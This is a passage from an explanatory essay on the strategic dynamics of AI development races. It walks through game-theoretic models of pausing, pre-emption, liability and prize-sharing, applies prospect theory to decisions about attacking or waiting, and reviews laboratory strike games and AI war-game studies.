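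When one state is far ahead, its pause may not be enough to stop the other from racing, even though the leader loses little by pausing. Suppose the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning if both states raced or both paused. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader pauses even if the laggard races. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from about 5 to 19 percent by racing alone, so it races unless C is above about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for the outcome in which only the laggard races.

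In this model, a "moratorium" is a temporary halt that ends in safe superintelligence. If both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely, so together they lose nothing by stopping. Under an indefinite ban, both would give up the prize, so they would need a stronger reason to accept it.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but admit that such estimates are very uncertain. They argue that governments see the danger as growing, citing opinion polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence of concern but weak evidence that any government puts C above the threshold, since founding an institute is much easier than giving up a lead. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with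 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when competitors deploy AGI.

In Tan's model, one of two players deploys first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Write V for the prize, I for the cost of deploying, S for the follower's share of the prize, π for the chance that the AGI is safe, and D for what a catastrophe would cost each player. The payoffs are

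Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is larger. Both payoffs contain the expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. What remains is

(1 − 2S)πV > I, which is the same as V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

This is the pre-emption threshold, and it doesn't contain D. Tan compares it with the break-even threshold, the prize at which the leader's own payoff rises above zero:

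V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose the follower gets no share of the prize, deploying reduces a player's payoff by 10, the AGI has a 0.5 chance of being safe, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 100. Each player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 20, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 120. Between these two values, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

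If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000, players still prefer to lead at 20, but the break-even threshold rises to 1,020, so the gap between the thresholds grows from 100 to 1,000. (Tan's May 2026 draft writes this gap the wrong way round, as the pre-emption threshold minus the break-even threshold, which falls as D grows.) The gap widens only because deployment becomes a worse bet, and the greater danger doesn't lead anyone in this version to deploy sooner.

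Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so Tan sets its payoff from waiting at about zero, and the threshold for striking then rises with the harm a nuclear war would cause. A player that waits in the AGI race can't count on surviving, because its rival's unsafe AGI would ruin it too.

### If the rival might also wait

This contrast is flawed because waiting in the AGI race is dangerous only if the rival deploys. If neither side deploys, there is no AGI and no catastrophe, so both payoffs are zero, as in the nuclear case. Tan's comparison between leading and following omits this possibility.

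Tan does not calculate what happens when it is put back, but the payoffs above are enough to do so. With a prize of 60, which lies inside the suicide region, and D at 100, the leader gets 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower gets −50. If both wait, each gets 0.

Let q be the probability that the rival will deploy if left alone, and suppose that a player who deploys now is sure to be first. Deploying gives it −30, while waiting gives it −50q on average. Deploying is therefore better only if q is above 60 percent. With D at 1,000, the leader gets −480 and the follower −500, and q has to be above 96 percent. In general, when the follower gets no share, a player should deploy at a loss only if

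q > 1 − (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).

As D grows, the right-hand side approaches 1. A player facing a larger catastrophe will deploy only if it is more certain that its rival will, so the danger deters it unless the rival is almost certain to deploy. This is again a stag hunt, in which players deploy mainly because they fear the other side will.

Zero is probably too low a value for mutual waiting, because players who wait can still deploy later. Once the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the leader's expected payoff from the same prize of 60 is 54 − 10 − 10 = 34. Counting that later payoff would make waiting even more attractive.

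This largely explains why Tan's result conflicts with that of Abraham and colleagues, in whose model two countries avoid the added danger if both hold back. Tan says the two models describe different stages. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have not yet started to race, whereas Tan assumes that the opponent will accelerate by default once a race is under way. Both results can be right on their own assumptions, and which one applies depends on whether a real competitor could still be persuaded to wait.

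Tan's assumption is most plausible when there are many competitors. If ten rivals each had an independent 30 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one did would be about 97 percent, which is just enough to justify deploying at a loss even with D at 1,000. Near-certainty that a rival will deploy is much harder to defend when there are only one or two serious rivals.

When a rival is certain to deploy, the danger of catastrophe is irrelevant to a player's choice only if that choice has no effect on how dangerous the deployment will be. Tan assumes that the AGI becomes safer as research continues, but compares the leader and the follower at the same moment and therefore at the same level of safety. Suppose instead that if one player held back, its rival would deploy later, when the chance of safety had risen from 0.5 to 0.6. On Tan's formula for safety research, that takes about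 a third more research time. With D at 100, leading is worth −30 and following −40, so the player should still lead. With D at 1,000, leading is worth −480 and following −400, so the player should wait.

### Believing oneself safer

A player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has another reason to go first, because it expects that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and writes it as D multiplied by the difference between the two AGIs' chances of being safe.

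Suppose a developer gives itself a 0.5 chance of deploying safely and its rival a 0.4 chance. In the earlier example, with a deployment cost of 10, D at 100 and no share for the follower, the premium is 10. This cancels the deployment cost and lowers the pre-emption threshold from 20 to 0, so the developer would rather deploy than let its rival do so even if there were nothing to win. With D at 1,000, the premium is 100 and the developer would go first even at a considerable loss, so the most worried competitor may be the most eager to race.

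If two developers each believe that they are the safer one, at least one of them must be wrong. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as examples of this belief.

But even a sincere belief that one is the safer developer is a reason to deploy only if the rival would otherwise go ahead. At a prize of 60, a developer with this belief still gets −30 by leading, and now expects −60 if its rival leads. By the same calculation as before, it should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so, down from 60 percent. With D at 1,000, the threshold falls from 96 to 80 percent. These reductions are substantial, but a promise by the rival could still change the decision.

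Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race. It might raise everyone's estimate of D, but D cancels out, and a higher D speeds up the race among players who think they are safer than their rivals. This prediction is too strong if the rival might wait. A disaster that raised D from 100 to 1,000 would raise the confidence a player needs before deploying, from 60 to 96 percent between equals. If both sides saw the same disaster and knew that the other had seen it, each would have better grounds for expecting restraint, though they would probably still need some way to check.

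### Races in which rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily on its own, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, both firms face a risk that may grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

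Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both firms raced, and by 5 percent if both developed AI only as fast as safety work allowed. Both firms would then do better with restraint if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 5 percent a year. This doesn't guarantee that restraint is stable, because each firm may still gain by pulling ahead.

Whether racing or restraint is stable depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is intermediate, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times no longer is. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also favour pacing.

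Tan's comparison leaves out one reason the size of the catastrophe matters, which is that a firm clearly ahead determines the risk by itself and can reduce it by stopping until safety or its rival catches up. If the risk is high, stopping is in the leader's own interest. The other firm therefore can't assume that the leader will race no matter what, and can sometimes hold back and rely on the leader's wish to survive. However, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms and a fixed pace of safety research, so they leave out races with more competitors and the temptation to cut safety research.

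In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing developers would go than developers bound by a common limit. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

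Gan separates two reasons for the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The first is that developers compete for a commercial prize. The second is a milder form of Tan's cancellation, in which each developer considers the harm its added speed could do to itself but ignores the harm to its rivals. If the contest for the prize is removed first, over 90 percent of the gap closes. The contest's share depends on which factor is removed first, and it averages 65 percent over both orders. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

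These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice. This method attributes to the contest whatever part of the choice the other motives can't explain. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour. The claim that competition for the prize matters a great deal is more reliable than any particular percentage.

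### Liability, prize-sharing and common rules

If competition makes developers ignore part of the danger, one remedy is to charge whoever deploys first. Tan proposes a private liability that falls on the leader alone. Unlike the loss from a catastrophe, which both players suffer, this liability does not cancel out when the leader compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. In the running example, a liability of 100 would raise the pre-emption threshold from 20 to 120, where deployment would break even for the leader without the liability. A liability of 200, or twice D, would raise it to 220, where deployment breaks even for the two players combined. Tan recommends the higher figure because each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe.

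No court could collect after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral before deploying, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The equations don't quite match this scheme, because in them the leader pays only when the AGI fails. Collateral of 100 that an uncertified developer was sure to forfeit would have the same effect as a liability of 200 that it had a 50 percent chance of paying.

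Tan acknowledges that no one could pay either sum if D stood for the ruin of the world. Tan thinks liability is more useful for disasters that people would survive, and notes that even a partial charge would raise the threshold. But a government that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance might accept losing its deposit.

Sharing the prize reduces the reward for going first. With D at 100, the follower must receive about 45 percent of the prize to raise the threshold to 220 under Tan's formula. With D at 1,000, the required share rises to 49.5 percent, and at an even split neither player gains anything by leading. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) earlier studied a similar idea, a promise to share exceptional profits from AI, using the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, sharing would act like lower enmity, since losing to a successful rival would be less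 bad.

Agreements to share the prize are hard to make credible because the winner would have to share it after winning. If AGI gave the winner dominance over everyone else, nobody could force it to share, and its rivals would know this beforehand. Rising and declining states face a similar commitment problem. A promise to share is more believable between companies under one government than between the United States and China.

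A limit on speed would address the race more directly. In Gan's model, making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common rule on speed. A developer that slows down alone also achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each developer gains as much as before by going faster. Openness would work better in theory, because if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research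 private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

Any of these rules would need monitoring, but whether knowing more about rivals makes the race safer depends on the model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose their precautions once and can't react to one another, more information usually increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find the reverse, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding with that rival. Tan expects both effects at different times. A leader with proof that its rival is years from AGI could take its time over safety, but a laggard with proof that its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring is therefore likely to help most if it starts early, when a developer that sees its rival speeding up can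 still respond without deploying.

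## How reference points change the choice between attacking and waiting

Most of the models so far assume that a decision-maker cares only about where she ends up. A leader who expects her country's position to be worth 60 would value it the same whether it was worth 100 or 30 last year. Experiments in psychology suggest that people often don't choose this way.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of people to imagine they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds, about a third of a typical family's monthly income. The group could then take another 500 for sure or an even chance of another 1,000, and 84 percent took the 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and had to choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In that group, 69 percent gambled. Yet both groups faced the same choice, between ending up with 1,500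 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. This is usually what they have now, but it can also be what they expected or hoped to have. The second group seems to have counted from 2,000, so both of its options looked like losses.

People also become less sensitive to changes the further they are from the reference point. Going from a gain of 100 to a gain of 200 feels like a bigger change than going from 1,100 to 1,200, and the same is true of losses. This diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious about gains, because the second half of a prize adds less than the first, and willing to gamble over losses, because the second half of a loss hurts less than the first.

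Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated its strength by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money. A typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of about $200. The median estimates give this value function:

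v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, and the factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion. These numbers are rough because the students' answers to the same question varied a good deal between sessions.

In prospect theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people treat a 5 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 11 percent, and a 90 percent chance as if it were about 77 percent. People therefore tend to buy insurance against unlikely losses even though they gamble to avoid likely ones.

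People also give extra weight to certainty. Kahneman and Tversky imagine someone forced to play Russian roulette who can pay to have one bullet removed from the gun. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, though both lower the chance of death by the same amount. If leaders think this way, a strike expected to eliminate one threat may appeal to them more than defences that lower their overall risk equally.

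### The same attack from different starting points

Suppose a state's position is worth 100 today but its rival is growing. If the state waits, its position will certainly fall to 60. If it attacks, it has an even chance of staying at 100 or falling to 15. The average outcome of attacking is 57.5, so a state that went by averages would wait.

This calculation leaves out probability weighting. If the state measures outcomes from today's 100, waiting is a loss of 40, which is worth −2.25 × 40^0.88, or −57.8. Attacking is equally likely to bring no loss or a loss of 85, which makes it worth half of −2.25 × 85^0.88, or −56.1, so the state attacks. If the state measures from 0, every outcome is a gain. Waiting is then worth 36.7 and attacking 34.2, so it waits.

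| Reference point | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, today's position | −57.8 | −56.1 | Attack |
| 60, the position it will have if it waits | 0 | −19.2 | Wait |
| 0 | 36.7 | 34.2 | Wait |

Diminishing sensitivity causes the reversal. A loss of 85 is more than twice as large as a loss of 40 but feels slightly less than twice as bad, so a 50% chance of losing 85 seems better than a certain loss of 40. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies the values of both options. Without that factor, attacking would be worth −24.9 and waiting −25.7, and the state would still attack.

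By itself, loss aversion discourages gambles that mix gains and losses. In the middle row, the state has already accepted its decline to 60, so an attack could bring a gain of 40 or a loss of 45, and the loss counts for much more. The state wouldn't attack unless victory raised its position to about 173. Decline therefore makes a state more willing to gamble only while it still measures itself against what it used to have, like the person Kahneman and Tversky describe who "has not made peace with his losses".

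The reversal also happens only when the choice is fairly close. A state that measures outcomes from 100 values the attack as much as a sure position of 61.3, and a state that measures from 0 values it as much as 55.3. The reference point therefore changes the decision only if waiting would leave the state between those numbers. Probability weighting widens the range to roughly 49 to 65, which strengthens the effect, but a state that could expect 80 by waiting should wait from either reference point.

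Kahneman and Tversky allowed for exceptions when a loss is intolerable. For example, people may become much more cautious near a loss that would force them to sell their home. A state that would be destroyed if its attack failed may be cautious for the same reason, even if it is losing ground.

One suggested way to reduce the effect of reference points is to describe each option by where it leaves the decision-maker. A leader should be less eager to gamble if her adviser says she can have 60 for sure, or an even chance of 100 or 15, than if the adviser describes the sure option as losing 40.

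### When both rivals think they are defending

In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, Levy used this research to predict that leaders will take more risks to keep their country's position than to improve it. Levy also predicted that after a setback, leaders will take more risk than expected value would justify to recover what they lost, and that leaders who have just gained something will soon treat it as theirs and take similar risks to defend it.

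These predictions imply that both sides in a conflict can see themselves as the defender. Suppose one state seizes territory worth 20 from another. The new owner quickly gets used to having it, while the old owner still counts it as lost, so both give the territory the weight of a loss. By the formula, losing 20 is worth about −31 and gaining 20 is worth about 14. If the old owner had accepted the new border, it would therefore give winning the territory back less than half as much weight.

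This difference also means that a threat to take 20 away from a state should provoke more resistance than a promise of 20 can overcome. Levy therefore expected it to be easier to deter a state from doing something new than to make it undo what it has already done, and easier to deter it from making gains than from recovering losses. He also expected states to cooperate more easily when dividing gains than when dividing losses.

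*A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (Berejikian 2002) applies prospect theory instead of rational choice to three standard deterrence games, and finds conditions for success and causes of failure that contradict the usual understanding. The declining state above shows how a threat that looks sufficient can fail. If the state compared average outcomes, a rival could deter it by ensuring that defeat would leave it below 20, but if it measures outcomes against 100, defeat would have to leave it below about 12. The rival could instead offer a small concession that raises the value of waiting from 60 to just over 61.3.

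*Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examines 100 trade disputes that the United States began under Section 301, its law against unfair foreign trade practices. American policymakers pushed harder when trying to avoid losses than when seeking gains. This fits loss aversion, but persisting in a trade dispute is very different from risking a war.

Pre-emption is a harder case than decline because waiting is also a gamble. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, quotes Robert Jervis's 1992 suggestion that leaders would tend to order a pre-emptive strike where, under expected-utility theory, they would cut their losses. That is plausible if the strike seems to offer the only chance of escaping without loss. But often waiting offers that chance instead, because the enemy may not attack.

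In the earlier example of a strike with a 75 percent chance of success, a leader who compares average losses should strike if she thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 percent. If she values the possible losses by the formula, with peace as her reference point, the threshold rises to 43 percent. Her willingness to gamble to avoid losses makes her slightly more patient, because even a successful strike brings some loss, while waiting might bring none.

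### Bargaining between two sides that feel entitled

In Fearon's bargaining model, two sides that know the odds of winning and can keep their promises always have a deal that both prefer to war. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* combines that model with Tversky and Kahneman's value function and compares four types of reference point. Maresca (2025) asked in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* whether prospect theory could leave the two sides with no deal that both would accept.

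In Maresca's simplest version, each side's reference point is the whole prize, so any compromise feels like a loss. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war but would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting. In Fearon's model, each would accept 45 percent, so a deal is possible. With an exponent of 0.88 and a loss factor of 2.25, each side in Maresca's model demands at least 52 percent. They can't both get that, so they fight, even though neither is hiding anything or likely to break a promise.

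Loss aversion alone can't produce this result. If the exponent is 1, each side would accept about 48 percent, so a deal is still possible. Either diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting can rule out every deal on its own if it is strong enough.

The result depends partly on how Maresca counts the costs of war. Maresca multiplies the loss of territory by 2.25 but subtracts the costs of fighting at face value. If those costs were also weighted as losses, each side would accept just under 49 percent, and a narrow range of deals would remain.

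Whether the two sides can reach a deal also depends on how much each feels entitled to. Maresca proves that if the biases are strong enough, neither side will settle for much less than its reference point, so incompatible claims lead to war. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated more moderate biases. With their estimates and no probability weighting, two sides that each felt entitled to 55 percent of the prize would each accept as little as 38 percent, because war could bring either a gain or a loss relative to that 55 percent, and loss aversion makes the gamble unattractive. In this example, a deal would be impossible only if each side felt entitled to about 90 percent of the prize or more.

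Maresca has in mind conflicts this extreme, such as the one between Israelis and Palestinians, in which some people on each side claim all the land. In such conflicts, sharing information or guaranteeing promises might not be enough, and mediators might have to change what each side believes it is owed.

### Objections from political science

Prospect theory doesn't predict what a leader's reference point will be. Tversky and Kahneman admit that they have no formal theory of framing, the process by which people settle on a reference point. A historian who already knows what a state did can therefore make the theory fit either outcome, by saying that the leader was measuring from 100 if the state attacked and from 60 if it waited.

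This is the most serious objection, but researchers can partly meet it by fixing the reference point before they examine the decision. They might use earlier speeches or internal papers that show which position the government regarded as normal. This works less well when advisers disagree or the situation keeps changing. Levy wrote that framing remained "highly subjective, poorly understood, and basically unexplored".

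O'Neill's more basic objection is that the term "risk-seeking" applies only when outcomes have a natural unit. A risk-seeking person prefers a gamble to its average outcome, and outcomes without such a unit have no average. Money and territory have natural units, but most decisions about war involve a mix of things, such as security and prestige, that don't. The positions of 100, 60 and 15 in the example above make sense only if such a unit exists.

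Even where units exist, a person's attitude to risk can depend on which unit we choose. O'Neill describes someone investing $10,000 for ten years who values an interest rate i at i^1.5. She would rather have an even chance of 10 or 30 percent interest than a sure 20 percent. But the same gamble produces about $26,000 or $138,000, and she would rather have the average, about $82,000, for sure. She is therefore risk-seeking when outcomes are measured in interest rates and risk-averse when they are measured in dollars, although her preferences are the same.

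O'Neill offers two ways to repair the idea. One is to compare people with each other, or one leader at different times. If a president demands an 80 percent chance of success before intervening abroad and later settles for 50 percent in a similar situation, he has become more willing to take risks, however the outcomes are measured. The other is to define risk-seeking by how people choose between combinations of goods. Someone is risk-seeking if they prefer an even chance of getting both a car and a boat or neither to being sure of getting exactly one. Combined with a theory of choice by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, this definition again implies that people are cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses. The predictions about declining states can therefore be kept, most easily as claims that leaders will accept worse odds than they did before.

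O'Neill also found that case studies mostly applied the label "risky" to decisions that had turned out badly. Researchers were more likely to study Kennedy's failed Bay of Pigs invasion than his successful blockade during the Cuban missile crisis. This selection makes leaders look more reckless than they were. Choosing cases by what leaders knew at the time would reduce the bias.

Rational models also predict that declining states will sometimes attack, because of the commitment problem, so even a well-chosen case of such an attack would not show that prospect theory was right. The theories differ when waiting has the higher expected value, as in the example with 60 and 57.5. A state maximizing expected value would wait regardless of its past, while a state that behaves as prospect theory predicts may attack if its reference point is still 100.

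Levy accepted that expected-utility theory could explain some of the evidence by assuming that people are cautious above the status quo and like to gamble below it. The theory has much more difficulty explaining why people change their choice when only the description changes. The best evidence for prospect theory would therefore come from comparing leaders who face the same prospects but start from different reference points. History rarely allows such comparisons, but experimenters can create them by describing the same choice in two ways.

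## What laboratory games, experiments on politicians and war games show

In a laboratory, a researcher can take away one player's ability to attack, or make a weak player strong halfway through a game, and see how the other player responds. Most of the games below use small sums of money and a button that destroys most of another player's share.

### Striking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave each player 1,500 yen and 60 seconds to decide whether to press a button. If neither player pressed, both kept everything. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. Pressing could not earn a player money, so a player would probably press only to hurt the other player or out of fear that the other player would press first.

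To separate these motives, the researchers ran a version in which only one player had a button. Only one of 26 people pressed it, compared with 16 of 32 when both players had one, so spite explains very little of the aggression. In a second experiment, with 132 people divided into two arbitrary groups, about 30 percent pressed the button, and they did so nearly as often against members of their own group as against members of the other.

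The people who pressed may have been acting sensibly rather than panicking. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, a player does better on average by pressing than by waiting once the partner is more than about 18 percent likely to press. Half of the players in the first experiment pressed, so those who pressed ended up with 1,175 yen on average and those who waited with 1,000. Their fear was justified because so many other players were afraid too, as in a stag hunt.

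*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes the original experiments and another in which 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan played for less money. They started with 1,000 yen, about $9, and the victim of a strike lost 500. By the same calculation, pressing paid only if the partner was more than 33 percent likely to press. Only 19 percent pressed, so waiting was the better choice. People may strike less when they have less to fear, but the starting sum and the time limit had also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

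In the same study, 30 percent of men pressed, compared with 5 percent of women. The 2013 experiments and a later study in three countries found no reliable difference between the sexes, so this result is weak evidence that men are more likely to press.

Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, found a similar motive in conflicts between groups. They varied how far players saw their own group as the attacker or the defender. People retaliated to protect their group, and also struck first at groups that might threaten it. When the researchers removed the threat, aggression fell substantially and the groups reached full peace.

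### Fear of particular rivals

Arbitrary laboratory groups have no history of war or rivalry. To test whether real nationality matters, Jing, Gries and colleagues (*War or Peace?*, 2017) ran the strike game with 115 students in the United States, 106 in China and 99 in Japan. Each student faced one partner from each country and knew only the partner's national flag. An American who pressed first kept $12 out of $14, and the victim lost all $14.

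Chinese students struck Japanese partners 20 percentage points more often than they struck fellow Chinese, and American partners 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese partners 25 points more often than they struck fellow Japanese, and American partners 11 points more often. The American students struck at almost the same rate whoever they faced. Jing and colleagues suggest that these students, who came from one university on the East Coast, may have been more liberal or more anxious not to seem racist than the Chinese and Japanese students.

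On average, the students guessed that between 34 and 62 percent of partners would strike, depending on the two players' nationalities. A chance of roughly 18 to 25 percent was enough to make striking the better choice. Students who expected more strikes were more likely to strike, but they made these guesses after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

Players who had struck could then switch to a blue button, which removed the danger but left both players with the same small loss. Most of them switched, whichever country their partner came from. Only 15 percent of all the Chinese students insisted on ruining a Japanese partner, and 24 percent of the Japanese students insisted on ruining a Chinese one. Some players were hostile, then, but most who attacked wanted safety and were willing to get it without ruining their partner.

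In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched one of two real CNN interviews about economic ties with China and then played for a few dollars. Those who saw the more hopeful interview struck Chinese partners less often than those who saw the gloomier one, but there was no such difference in strikes against Japanese partners. No group played without watching an interview, so we can't tell how much the hopeful one calmed people and how much the gloomy one alarmed them.

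### Arms races with a strike button

In these games each pair meets once and can't build up weapons. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, instead let two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could strike, which wiped out the other's earnings, sharply reduced what the victim could earn later, and ended the victim's ability to strike. They ran four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. Players showed no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and in the worst case about 80 percent of them struck. When players came to trust each other, they were much less hostile.

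Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" (called a token in the instructions) for A$1. A player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90 percent of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did. Players earned A$31.50 on average for about an hour's participation.

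Rockets and strikes cost money and earn nothing. If players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, they would never buy a rocket or strike. But players in the first two versions below spent an average of more than A$7 each on rockets, and some pairs in every version ended in a strike.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's stocks | 13 of 29 (45%) |
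| The same, but stocks are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and stocks are visible | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, but the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the basic version, 12 pairs bought a rocket in every round, stayed level and never fought. This cost each player A$12, more than a third of what the average participant took home. In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind at some point. Nine players struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead, and four more struck later.

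Hiding the stocks made strikes much rarer, and one of the three players who did strike said it was a mistake. This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, who argued that secret arming makes war more likely, but the attackers in the two cases are uncertain about different things. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the stronger state is fairly sure to win today and worries that its rival is secretly catching up. In the experiment, a player who struck without knowing the other's stock risked destroying herself. Secrecy can therefore deter an attack when it hides how strong a rival already is, but provoke one when it hides whether the rival is about to become strong.

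A small lead was especially dangerous. In the version where one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came while the gap was still half a rocket. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half. A player with that much of a lead has time to respond because she stays ahead even if her rival buys another rocket, while a player only half a rocket ahead may lose her lead in a single round. However, the players chose these gaps themselves, and the pairs with wide gaps may have contained calmer people. The overall increase in strikes over the basic version was also only just statistically significant.

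In the trading version, the two players could divide A$7 in each round if they agreed on the shares, and a strike ended all further trade. About nine in ten agreements split the money evenly. The prospect of more such deals cut the strike rate from 70 to 27 percent, but players still did not feel safe enough to disarm and spent about as much on rockets as they had without trade.

### Fighting before power shifts

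All these games concern pre-emptive attack. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) describes a game about preventive attack. In each of two stages, a rising player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a declining player either accepts or fights for all of both sums. Only the declining player can fight, so fear of being attacked can't influence her decision. Her chance of winning is higher in the first stage than in the second. Like the declining state in the earlier example of the commitment problem, she should fight at once if her early advantage is large enough and fighting isn't too expensive.

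People fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could bind himself to his second offer, as Fearon and Powell would have predicted. But the differences were much smaller than in their theory, which implies that every pair should fight in one version of the game and none in another. Some pairs avoided fighting without a binding promise, and others fought when a good deal was available.

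Letting the two players exchange non-binding messages beforehand also reduced the number of wars, as did having the same two people play together throughout. When fighting was very expensive, wars almost disappeared as long as the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. Making large concessions early is fairly practical advice for a rising power, because it doesn't depend on the other side believing a promise.

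Abbink and colleagues also discuss a 2011 experiment by Dustin Tingley, which used a game with no fixed end. Tingley found more preventive wars when players had reason to give the future more weight. Caring about the future usually helps cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a declining player faces bad deals later, so the more the future matters to her, the more she gains by fighting now. This is consistent with the finding that repeated play reduced wars, because in that experiment the same two people went through the whole rise and decline many times and could earn a reputation for keeping the peace.

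### Do politicians react to framing?

Prospect theory is based largely on people's answers to questions about imaginary sums of money. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested whether it holds beyond the groups that first answered those questions. They asked 4,098 people in 19 countries Kahneman and Tversky's original questions, adjusting the sums for local currencies. The original results held for 94 percent of the questions, though some effects were weaker.

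Experiments have found biases in politicians' decisions too, even though politicians make risky decisions for a living and have come through a lot of competition to reach office. In 2017, Jona Linde and Barbara Vis reported that members of the Dutch parliament chose between gambles broadly as prospect theory predicts. A year later, Lior Sheffer and colleagues published experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The way a choice was described strongly affected the risks these politicians would take, and they were more inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing course of action because of what they had already spent on it.

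This is decent evidence that political experience doesn't remove framing effects, but much weaker evidence about war. The politicians answered short questions alone, without advisers and with at most some money at stake. The options were also already framed as gains or losses, whereas governments in a crisis argue about how to frame them.

### War games about AI

War games give players more freedom. Players act as governments or companies, choose their own moves and deal with the consequences over several hours. The most relevant series is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft or Baidu as they compete to build "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

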